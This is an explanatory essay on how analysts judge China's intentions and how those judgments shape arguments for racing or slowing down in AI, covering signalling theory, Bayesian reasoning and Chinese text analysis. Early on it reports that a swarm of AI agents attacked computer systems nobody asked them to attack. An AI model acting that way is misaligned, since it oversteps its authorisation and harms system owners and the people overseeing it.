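# How China's intentions are assessed and how the assessments are used in arguments about an AI race

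## Capabilities, intentions and the AI race argument

Assessing China's intentions means judging what its leaders plan or want to do, especially abroad. American officials and scholars have argued about this for more than twenty years. Some conclude that China's leaders want Taiwan and the other territory they already claim, and little more. Others conclude that they want to dominate Asia and eventually displace the United States as the leading power. The dispute now matters for AI because many American arguments for building it quickly, or for keeping advanced chips out of China, start from a view of what China would do if it had the best AI.

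One such argument is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In it, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

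*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and attacks a passage in which Amodei wrote that a slowdown by American AI companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). If they slow by more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the CCP "will pull ahead". He argued that those projects would risk losing control of their systems, and that if they avoided this, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

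Under this rule, if the United States leads by six months, it can slow down by six months at most. The size of the lead is disputed, however. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead at a few months in research but about nine to one in computing power, which would leave far more room to slow down. The lead also does not stay fixed during a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. These disagreements are about capabilities, and better data would narrow them.

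But the ceiling also rests on a judgment about what the CCP would do with a lead in AI, which is why Amodei calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger". If the laboratories with the same models and chips were French, the ceiling would lose most of its purpose, and Amodei would have them coordinate with the American ones. It would keep some purpose, because a careless laboratory can lose control of a system whatever its government wants.

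### Means and plans

Capabilities are the military, economic and technical means a state has. Intentions are what its leaders plan or want to do. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, referred to both in a 2022 speech when he said that China was the only country that both wanted to remake the international order and was gaining the power to do so. *What Does China Want?*, a Pekingnology newsletter post on a scholarly article of the same name, quotes this line and gives figures on China's power, though no such figures exist for its intentions. China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, it spends almost $300 billion a year on defence, and its stock of nuclear warheads is growing fast.

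Intentions are harder to observe than capabilities. They exist in the minds of a few people, and "China wants" is shorthand for what those people want. *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) defines "Beijing" as the most senior CCP leadership, with Xi Jinping at the centre. Outsiders do not see these people make decisions. Leaders planning a conquest gain by sounding peaceful, so their statements are suspect. Some intentions may not have formed yet. Xi, for example, may not have decided what he would do with an AI far more capable than humans. Plans also change faster than fleets. Finally, an observer can be right about a goal and wrong about the means. China's leaders say openly that they want Taiwan, but this does not establish whether or when they would go to war for it.

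Analysts sometimes infer China's intentions from its military capabilities. *What Does China Want?*, an essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, describes the armed forces China has built in this century as "appropriate to larger aspirations than mere survival" and compares China with Germany before 1914. Capabilities are some evidence of intentions, since a country without landing ships is not about to invade an island. But a navy strong enough to take Taiwan against American opposition could also threaten the Philippines, so its size is consistent with a plan to do either.

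Scobell and He think this habit leads American analysts to assume the most ambitious aims that China's hardware would allow. It can also make China seem more likely to back down than it is. In April 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent and, judging by trade figures alone, expected China to give way because its economy depends on exports. China's leaders answered with tariffs of their own and restrictions on rare earths because, on Scobell and He's account, giving in quickly to foreign pressure would have made the party look weak at home.

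### Two readings of China's aims

On the irredentist reading, China wants to recover territory it regards as lost, above all Taiwan, and its territorial aims stop at the land and sea it already claims. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), the article behind the Pekingnology post, uses a large study of Chinese official texts to defend a version of this reading. The shorter essay *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) points to territory that China's leaders do not claim. The Qing empire, which ruled until the early twentieth century, covered 13 million square kilometres at its height, and China today covers 9.42 million. Beijing makes no claim to almost four million square kilometres of former Qing territory in what are now Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia.

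On the expansionist reading, China wants regional or global dominance, which goes beyond its present claims. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy, has written that after taking Taiwan, China could move on to the Philippines and perhaps Vietnam. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues that Beijing has long worked to displace the United States as world leader.

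Both readings include Taiwan among the places China seeks to control, so an invasion of the island would do little by itself to show which is right. China could go to war even if the irredentist reading is correct. Better evidence would come from how China treats places it does not claim, or from whether its claims grow as it gets stronger.

An older distinction is between status quo powers, which are broadly content with the existing international order, and revisionist powers, which want to change it. In *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003), Johnston checked China's foreign policy against a set of indicators and found some of its behaviour closer to the status quo type than a growing number of sceptics allowed. Kang and colleagues call China a status quo power. But a government with limited, century-old claims can still upset the order by pressing them. In a reply to Kang and colleagues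 reproduced by the research group ChinaMed (2026), one critic makes this point, writing that war in the Taiwan Strait "would shatter the regional status quo". Much of the disagreement over the label is about whether taking Taiwan by force would count as revision.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's chapter *Theories of Intentions and the Problem of Attention* offers a finer scale. It classifies how one state may see another by how much change the other wants and how determined it is to get it. The five types are the unlimited expansionist, the limited expansionist, two kinds of opportunist, and the status quo power. On that scale, a China that would fight for Taiwan and then stop is a limited expansionist, between the two extremes. Scobell and He also put China somewhere in the middle. They describe a real danger to American interests, which they attribute to Chinese leaders' fear that the United States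 means to break up their country and end party rule, rather than to a detailed plan for world domination.

### Fear on both sides

If Scobell and He are right about that fear, American precautions could make matters worse by creating a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, whatever either intends. The response to Amodei's essay is a small example. Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, so that American companies would have room to be careful. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry saw the essay as more proof that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in the field.

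The ministry would probably have protested at chip limits whether or not anyone there felt threatened, so its words are weak evidence of fear. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, in which Liu reasons that if he slacked off, other companies' models would "develop all the same", so he has to join the arms race. He adds that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu's reasoning is close to Amodei's with the names exchanged, though one researcher does not speak for the Politburo.

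How far the security dilemma explains the rivalry depends on what each government wants. If both mainly want safety, each can reassure the other through restraint. If China's leaders want dominance, American restraint gives them an opportunity to pursue it, and American precautions are a sensible response to a real danger. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Sebastian Rosato doubts that governments can ever tell which case they are in. He argues that even Britain and the United States were acutely uncertain of each other's intentions and competed for security during their rapprochement of 1895 to 1906, and he expects Washington and Beijing to do the same.

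Threat inflation is a different fault. It means making public claims about a danger that go beyond what the evidence supports. Shultz accuses Amodei of something like it, for implying without evidence that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. An inflated claim can later turn out to be true, because the test is whether the evidence at the time supported it. For example, a commentator who had seen only the growth of China's navy and claimed that China planned to conquer the Philippines would be inflating the threat even if China did have such a plan.

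### Four claims inside the race argument

An AI race argument holds that a country must adopt some policy because a rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead in AI. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei repeated a short form of it that opponents of AI legislation use, "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead", and called it absolutely correct. Written out in full, the argument can contain four separate claims:

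1. China seeks dominance beyond its present claims.
2. China is racing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) or for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them.
3. China would use a lead in AI to coerce others.
4. The proposed policy would reduce the danger and not provoke it.

Few arguments depend on all four claims, though people often assert them together. Amodei's ceiling does not require claim 1, since a government that wanted only Taiwan could still use AI-driven drones to take it. It also does not require China to be racing for superintelligence, since Chinese laboratories could pull ahead of a slowing rival by continuing at their usual speed. It does require claim 3, because the ability to dominate democracies is a danger only if someone might use it.

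The practical half of Claim 3 is whether a lead in AI would turn into usable force. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a report to Congress, assumes that it would, stating that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* doubts this because electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communication, transport and logistics, but accepts that AI may move faster if it speeds up its own development. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which lead is meant, since the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more vehicles and in more factories, which is where drones are made.

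Other policies depend on claim 2. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious and negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would resume development only if the talks fail and the CCP seems "determined to race to superintelligence come what may". China's territorial aims matter little to this argument, because Lifland is worried about an AI that its makers cannot control, which would be no safer if it came from a country with modest territorial aims.

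The link between claims 1 and 3 is the hardest to judge. Kang and colleagues argue that China's aims have stayed the same while its power has grown enormously, which is evidence against claim 1 and seems to be evidence against claim 3. A reader's comment under Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* disputes the inference about claim 3. It argues that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence could take over the world with almost no risk or loss, and so "obviously they would do so". That is an assertion about human nature, and it would apply to any government, including the American one. Still, the comment identifies a real gap in the argument. Leaders' restraint when conquest was risky and destructive is some evidence about them, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if it no longer was.

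Claim 4 can fail even when the other three hold. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". By this argument, an open sprint becomes more dangerous the more hostile China's leaders are. Some measures pass the test whatever China wants. For example, guarding American laboratories against the theft of their models passes because it protects a lead without threatening anyone.

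None of the four is a claim about China's form of government, though race arguments often begin there. Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 opens with "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to an earlier piece by Amodei, objects that authoritarian rule is "an internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others, whereas aggression beyond its borders does. The objection is logically sound. How a government treats its own citizens may be evidence of how it will treat foreigners, but that inference needs separate support. *The CCP's Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), by Democrats on the House committee on the CCP, tries to provide it by citing both repression in Hong Kong and the party's backing of Russia, North Korea and Iran, but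 only the backing of those regimes bears directly on foreign aims. One can also oppose a Chinese lead for the sake of people in China, who, as Amodei concedes, would probably suffer most from AI in the CCP's hands. That is a serious reason, but it does not show that anyone abroad is in danger.

### Who makes the assessments

Several groups make these judgments, using different material. Intelligence agencies draw on secret sources and write formal estimates, usually with a stated probability and level of confidence. Leaders form impressions in meetings and calls, and the two sides can give different accounts of the same conversation. Scobell and He note that after Trump and Xi spoke for two hours in February 2026, Trump listed Taiwan as one topic among several, while Chinese state media reported a warning from Xi to treat arms sales to the island with "extreme caution". Scholars work mostly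 from open sources and argue in print, as in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a set of replies to Kang and colleagues. Think tanks and congressional commissions turn such work into recommendations. The groups overlap a good deal. Colby and Doshi, for example, have both published books on China's aims and made policy on China.

AI companies joined the argument more recently. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate, described the CCP's "technology playbook" and called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap in AI. A company that trains AI models has direct knowledge of how much chips matter, but not of the Politburo's intentions, and it has a stake in how those intentions are judged. The state-run Global Times emphasized that stake in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted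 AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in its coverage that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The newspaper also has an interest, since it belongs to the CCP, whose intentions are in question.

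## What evidence can show about a state's intentions: the theory

Anyone judging China's intentions, whether an intelligence agency or an AI company, needs evidence that would differ depending on whether China's aims are limited or broad. Scholars of international relations disagree about how often such evidence exists, and some think it almost never does between great powers.

### Whether governments can know a rival's plans

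Offensive realists give the most pessimistic answer. They start from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) summarise their view, every state has to assume the worst about the others, and even states that mean each other no harm end up in conflict. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, called Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* "by far the best study on that subject".

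Rosato had made his case earlier, in the article "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers" and then in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief for the journal International Security. Even democracies keep their plans for war secret, so outsiders have to infer them from other evidence. Rosato considers the kinds of evidence they might use and rejects each one.

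Rosato begins with a state's character. Historians have the archives of Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union, but they still disagree about whether those states wanted security or hegemony. Even a settled answer would be of limited help, he adds, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying its rivals. Shared ideology doesn't guarantee benign intentions either. In the First World War, Germany fought four other liberal great powers, if the Kaiser's Germany counts as liberal, which is debatable.

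He also doubts that conduct reveals much about a state's intentions. Great powers rarely cut their forces by much, because a deep cut would leave them exposed. They need a mix of weapons for several purposes, and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 failed to sort offensive arms from defensive ones. International institutions cannot hold powerful members to the rules. Past behaviour is a good guide only while the same leader faces the same circumstances. Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present plans would go out of date as leaders, technology and the balance of power changed. He therefore thinks competition between Washington and Beijing is inevitable if China keeps rising.

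Rosato makes a strong case that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but to show that competition is inevitable he must also assume that governments cooperate only when they are confident. A government can reasonably cooperate with a rival that is probably peaceful, so long as it would survive being wrong. Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a state that could survive a surprise attack need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain well enough that it could wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it interfered early and often in its neighbours' affairs.

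Other scholars reject Rosato's scepticism more directly. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, replied to his article in the same journal. In Charles Glaser's rational theory of international politics, a state's best policy depends partly on what it knows about its rival's motives, and the rival can improve that knowledge through its arms policy. David Edelstein, writing in 2002 about rising powers, argued that other states form their beliefs about a state's intentions from its domestic politics and conduct. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed mathematically that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

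Kydd uses the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, whose concessions reassured the West. Rosato cites the same years as one of the periods when supposed friends still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. Both accounts can be true, because Kydd asks whether costly concessions reduced Western fear of the Soviet Union, while Rosato asks whether anything removed it. Much of their dispute comes from this difference in standard. Someone deciding on a policy toward China usually needs only Kydd's standard, because a change in the probability that China has hostile intentions can be enough to change which policy is sensible.

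### Why the same firm policy can help or harm

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how states that want to avoid a war bring one about. These are now called the spiral model and the deterrence model, as in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*.

The spiral and deterrence models predict different responses to a firm policy, such as a new restriction on a rival's trade. In the spiral model, the rival initially wants little, but the restriction frightens or angers its leaders, who arm and adopt wider aims. The first government concludes that its punishment was too mild and punishes again, so two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, the rival is probing for weakness. Firmness stops it, whereas its leaders learn from a concession that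 threats work and demand more. The most dangerous moment comes when the conceding government finally stands firm, because the rival's leaders, used to winning, ignore the warning and go too far.

Both mistakes have historical examples. Jervis thinks that British leaders in the 1930s were too ready to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but it "helped destroy Europe". Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, made the opposite error in 1949. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, he suggested that any nation which felt threatened by the treaty should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Anyone who reasons this way assumes that the rival knows the treaty is harmless, and so will take a protest as a sign of guilt even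 when the rival is simply afraid.

The MIT notes list conditions that favour one model or the other. Threats work best on an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is only testing whether others have noticed. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that does not know it is one, and the notes' example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival is strong, when its claim is illegitimate, or when the concession would help it take more. Conceding advanced AI chips plausibly meets the last condition, since a state can use them to develop better weapons and AI.

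These conditions are hard to check in practice. Political scientists writing for Good Authority say that most scholars accept both models but that the literature gives little guidance about when each one dominates. The conditions are hard to check partly because a rival's immediate reaction to a firm policy can look the same in both models. A frightened rival protests and builds up its military, and an ambitious one that has met resistance may do the same.

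The best response to China depends on the motives behind its aims as well as the aims themselves. *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser 1992) distinguishes "greedy" states, which expand because they want what others have, from states that expand because they feel insecure. Firmness should restrain greedy states but may lead insecure ones to expand further. A China with expansionist aims might therefore respond badly to pressure if fear had produced those aims. A China that wanted only Taiwan might see American concessions over the island as an invitation and American pressure elsewhere as a threat, so firmness could work over Taiwan and backfire elsewhere.

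### How a costly signal separates one kind of state from another

If a rival with hostile aims and one without would make the same protests and build the same weapons, an observer has to find an act that only one of them would choose. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would have to give up too much to fake. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), counts an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover or severely limits what it can do later.

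An example with invented numbers shows how such a signal works. Suppose a rising power can sign a binding agreement never to build naval bases overseas. Signing would lose a state with only local aims 2, since it has little use for the bases, and an expansionist state 30. If either one signs, its neighbours trust it more and arm less, which is worth 10 to it. The state with local aims therefore signs, for a net gain of 8, while the expansionist state refuses because it would end up 20 worse off. An observer who knew these values could tell which kind of state it was by whether it signed.

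Talk alone fails this test because neither kind of state gives up anything by talking. If the rising power could win the 10 by announcing that it would never want bases, both kinds would announce it.

Costly signals can also fail to reveal a state's intentions. In the same example, if trust were worth 40 to the expansionist state because it could use the quiet years to build up its strength, it would gain 10 overall by signing. Both kinds of state would then sign, so a signature would not distinguish them. If instead even the peaceful state needed some bases to protect its trade, and so lost 15 by signing, neither kind would sign, and a refusal would not distinguish them either.

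Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that both failures are common when a state is trying to show that it is harmless, and much less common when it is trying to show that it will fight. A leader can make a threat convincing by publicly vowing to defend some piece of land, because he will look weak at home if he backs down. This hurts only a leader who was bluffing. Promises of restraint rarely work this way, since voters seldom punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival. A peaceful state therefore has to use signals that hurt it even when it is sincere, such as arms cuts that leave it more exposed to third countries, and many peaceful states will choose not to send them.

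Beijing can far more easily convince outsiders that it would fight over Taiwan than that it wants nothing beyond its present claims. A shortage of convincing reassurance is therefore only weak evidence that China is expansionist, because a China with limited aims would also struggle to reassure others.

A rising power's good behaviour reveals little about its intentions while it is weak, because bad behaviour would provoke stronger states into blocking its rise. Yoder thinks this explains why Americans found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the existing order, but it would have behaved in much the same way if it had wide ambitions. Britain had a related difficulty in the late nineteenth century, when it could not tell whether the protectionist United States disliked free trade or was just benefiting from a trading order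 that Britain paid for. So a weak state's aggression reveals more than its good behaviour does, and restraint becomes stronger evidence of good intentions as a state grows powerful enough to do without it.

A state's weapons can also reveal its intentions. Jervis argues that where defensive arms look different from offensive ones and work at least as well, states content with the status quo can recognise each other by what they buy. They also get early warning of an attack, since an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first. But defences can also make aggression elsewhere easier, as Germany's western forts did. In 1936, Hitler's foreign minister explained that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid.

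AI is poorly suited to signals of this kind. It has uses in every field, so there is no obvious defensive version to buy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Even a sincere government would struggle to prove that it had kept a promise to hold back its strongest models.

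Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows that even cheap talk, such as a private threat, can carry information when it might damage the whole relationship between two countries. A government that cares only mildly about an issue will not take that risk, so the threat suggests that the government cares a lot. Some diplomatic warnings are therefore informative, but the argument applies less to reassurances, which seldom put a relationship at risk.

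### Turning evidence into a probability

Costly and cheap signals are the ends of a scale, and most evidence lies somewhere between them. An item's place on the scale depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, one converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

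The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst gives the expansionist reading of China a 40% chance and the irredentist reading 60%, so the odds are 0.67. The analyst then learns that China is spending heavily to make its own advanced chips. The probability of this spending is 95% if China is expansionist, and 90% if it has limited aims and faces American chip restrictions. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to 0.70 and the probability of the expansionist reading from 40% to about 41%. The spending may be enormous and may matter a great deal for the balance of power, but it is almost no evidence about China's aims.

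Suppose an expansionist China would have a 50% chance of claiming territory it has never claimed before within ten years, and a limited one a 5% chance. If China makes such a claim, the ratio is 10, the odds rise to 6.7, and the analyst's belief that China is expansionist rises from 40% to about 87%. If ten years pass without a new claim, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and the belief falls to about 26%. The absence of a claim changes the belief less than a claim would, because even an expansionist China had a 50% chance of not making one. Two years without a claim would change it even less.

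Weak evidence also leaves disagreements almost unchanged. Two analysts who start at 20% and 70% will move to about 21% and 71% after hearing of the chip spending. A new territorial claim would instead move them to about 71% and 96%, so both would be above 50%.

Analysts can easily make the mistake of counting one fact many times. Ten newspaper reports of the same chip programme are one piece of evidence, so the probability of the expansionist reading should still be 41%. An analyst who treated the reports as independent would multiply the odds by 1.06 ten times and arrive at about 53%. *Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's book, discusses his opponents' argument that many clues, each nearly worthless alone, can together be a dependable guide. That is mathematically correct if the clues are independent. But a subsidy, a speech about self-reliance and a new chip factory may all follow from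 one decision in Beijing, and counting them separately would then repeat the mistake.

The probabilities assigned to the evidence are judgments too, and most serious disputes are about them. Jervis notes that states content with what they have sometimes seek control of land beyond their borders, as a buffer or to secure supplies. Someone persuaded by this might put the chance that a limited China would make a new claim at 25% instead of 5%. The same claim would then raise the belief only to 57%. Writing the numbers down shows where people disagree but does not settle the disagreement. Leaders seldom reason this way, and Yarhi-Milo found that they sometimes ignore costly signals and trust vivid impressions from personal meetings.

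### From a belief to a policy

Choosing a policy requires estimating how bad each outcome would be, as well as how probable it is. Suppose the United States can either race to build advanced AI or hold back, with the following losses (the numbers are again invented).

| | China is expansionist | China's aims are limited |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 100 | 5 |
| Race | 40 | 30 |

Racing reduces the loss by 60 if China is expansionist, but increases it by 25 if China's aims are limited, because of the expense, tension and lost cooperation. Racing is therefore the better choice when the probability that China is expansionist is above 25 / (25 + 60), or about 29%. The analysts at 40% and 87% should favour racing. At 40%, the expected loss is 34 from racing and 43 from holding back. The analyst who came down to 26% after ten quiet years should narrowly prefer to hold back.

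The table leaves out the chance that racing ends in an accident. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race to superintelligence: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI, whoever builds it first. If hurried work adds an expected loss of 20 to racing in both columns, racing is better than holding back by only 40 if China is expansionist, and worse by 45 if its aims are limited. The threshold rises to 45 / 85, or about 53%, so the analyst at 40% should now hold back, despite having learned nothing new about China.

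Here the double-counting error changes the recommendation. An analyst who mistook ten reports of one chip programme for ten separate facts would put the probability of the expansionist reading at 53.4%, just over the new threshold of 52.9%, and would recommend a race. The programme should have moved the estimate by only one percentage point.

The harm from accidents depends partly on the rival's position in the race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with the uncertainty of a patent race. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so information about how close the rival is matters as much to the choice as information about what it wants.

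Racing may also change how the rival behaves. If an American sprint frightened a China with limited aims into arming, as the spiral model predicts, the loss in that box of the table might be 50 instead of 30. Leaving out any loss from accidents, the threshold would then be about 43%, and the analyst at 40% should again hold back. If an expansionist China gave up when it met resistance, as the deterrence model predicts, racing would look better.

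Changing the 5 in the table can make the assessment of China's aims nearly irrelevant. The 5 is based on the assumption that a China with limited aims would do little harm with a lead in AI. Someone who accepts Amodei's ceiling on slowing down might put the loss at 30 instead. Leaving accidents aside, racing would then be as good as holding back against a China with limited aims and better against an expansionist one. It would therefore be the better choice at any probability above zero that China is expansionist, and evidence about Beijing's aims toward the Philippines would hardly affect the decision.

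American officials had a version of this dispute in the early Cold War, when they argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". They disagreed about the 100 in the table, the loss from not racing against an expansionist rival, so two officials could have agreed about Stalin's intentions and still taken opposite sides. If the true figure were 60, racing would save only 20 against an expansionist rival, and the threshold would be about 56% even without counting the risk of accidents.

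## Evidence from Chinese official texts and speeches

Chinese leaders publish a great deal about what they want, and they could say most of it whether or not they meant it. Scholars study these texts anyway, partly because they are written mainly for readers in China. The CCP has about 100 million members, who learn the party line largely from speeches, newspapers and training courses. Leaders could not hide a policy completely from foreigners in these texts without also hiding it from many of the officials who have to carry it out.

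### Which texts carry authority

Chinese officials learn what the leadership thinks from editorials in the party's newspaper, not from professors' opinion articles. Kang, Wong and Chan explain in an introduction reprinted by Pekingnology that they chose the material for *What Does China Want?* with this in mind. They used the *People's Daily*, which represents the party's Central Committee as well as the state; speeches by Xi and other senior officials; and *Qiushi*, a magazine that publicises the party's latest policy directions.

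Columns in the *People's Daily* also differ in authority. In *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda*, Carothers picks four of its columns on foreign affairs and describes two, Guojiping and Zhongsheng, as the most authoritative on the leadership's views. "Zhongsheng" sounds like the Chinese for "voice of the Central Committee", so regular readers know the column gives the Committee's opinion.

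However, the party's publications do not always express a single view. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) proposes a model of "layered publicity", in which rivals inside the party make their case in official and semi-official publications. Each layer gives context for the others, so a patient reader can find a struggle between left and right behind the party's outward unity. Western analysts once read the Soviet press similarly. If the model is right, a striking phrase in one journal may be a faction's bid for influence rather than the leadership's plan.

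Scholars also compare what Beijing tells foreigners with what it tells its own citizens. FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), testimony published by an American think tank, describes propaganda officials who craft different narratives for the two audiences. Blocked websites and the language barrier help keep each audience from seeing what the other is told. Scobell and He recommend checking internal outlets against external ones because leaders who talked of peace abroad and conquest at home would reveal their intentions to anyone who read both. They think Beijing's account of its priorities is consistent across the two.

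Once scholars have chosen their texts, they can count words or read closely. Counting can cover thousands of articles and makes it harder to build a case from a few alarming quotations, but researchers still have to decide which words to count and what a high number means. The China Media Project mocked experts who rushed to put the buzzwords from a major report by Xi into spreadsheets. Its writer merged three experts' graphs into one, using his own counts, to illustrate how such work can add to the confusion. Close reading recovers the context of a phrase, but it gives a reader who expects to find ambition more freedom to find it.

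### What Kang, Wong and Chan found

Kang, Wong and Chan drew on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches for an article published in *International Security* in the summer of 2025. They used computer-assisted text analysis to track China's stated goals over time, focusing on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States".

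According to a review posted with their Sinica Podcast interview, the three scholars found that Chinese leaders overwhelmingly use the word "struggle" (*douzheng*) about domestic problems such as corruption, poverty and governance. In English, the word sounds like a call to fight.

The line about East and West has attracted more attention in Washington. Xi has used it since 2021, and some American analysts interpret it as a wish to overtake the United States. Kang and colleagues found it in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They read it as describing a trend, not a goal, and point out that Xi often follows it with a much less noticed statement that China has no intention of changing or replacing the United States. In an internal speech in 2023, Xi used the line to praise China's domestic policies as a model for developing countries, but stressed that the model could not be exported.

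They also examined 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. The main theme was cooperation, and Xi mentioned the country most often alongside ideas such as engagement and development. They then closely read, in Chinese and in English translation, 290 speeches that Xi and two of his foreign ministers, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, gave between 2012 and 2025. None of the speeches expressed a desire for China to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone. Xi did not call for Chinese global leadership even at the party's centenary in 2021, an obvious occasion for it.

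Kang and colleagues conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". They call the aims unambiguous because Beijing states its core interests clearly. A white paper of September 2011, issued before Xi took power, listed political stability, sovereignty and territorial integrity, the party's primacy, and economic and social development, and the list has not changed under Xi. They call the aims enduring because nearly all of them go back to the Qing dynasty. In 1895, for example, the Qing negotiator Li Hongzhang told Japan that Taiwan was a province and that China could not cede it. They call the aims limited because China's claims have not grown with its power, as many theorists would have expected. They infer that the American military build-up in the Pacific is unnecessary and may create the danger it is meant to prevent.

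The count of 32 is weaker support for this than it looks, because it shows only that the slogan is not a regular part of the party's daily messaging. A leadership could take an idea very seriously in its planning and still rarely print it, especially if the idea alarmed foreigners. The 290 speeches are better evidence because the three scholars read them in full context, but most are by a head of state and his diplomats, whose job includes reassuring other governments.

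### What the counts miss

In January 2026, Kang, Wong and Chan repeated in *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (2026) that Chinese leaders' rhetoric had been clear and consistent. That summer, a year after their original article, *International Security* printed four letters in reply, along with an answer from Kang, Wong and Chan. The letters were from Doshi, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall (writing together), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou. Doshi questioned the three scholars' method. *We want to know what China wants*, published by Pearls and Irritations, reports that critics also accused them of picking evidence that suited their argument.

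Ghiselli and Hall made the more specific criticism that a search for "the United States" will miss much of what Chinese leaders say against it, because Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms. For example, the national security white paper that China's government published in May 2025 complains that "some countries have launched tariff wars, trade wars, technology wars" against China. Scobell and He think Washington is clearly the main culprit Beijing has in mind, but a search for "the United States" would miss that sentence.

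If Xi names the United States when he wants to be polite and says "some countries" when he does not, a collection of only the speeches that name it will look friendlier than his speeches as a whole. This could affect the finding that cooperation dominates the 176 speeches. It is less likely to affect the close reading of 290 speeches, because a human reader would recognise the euphemism.

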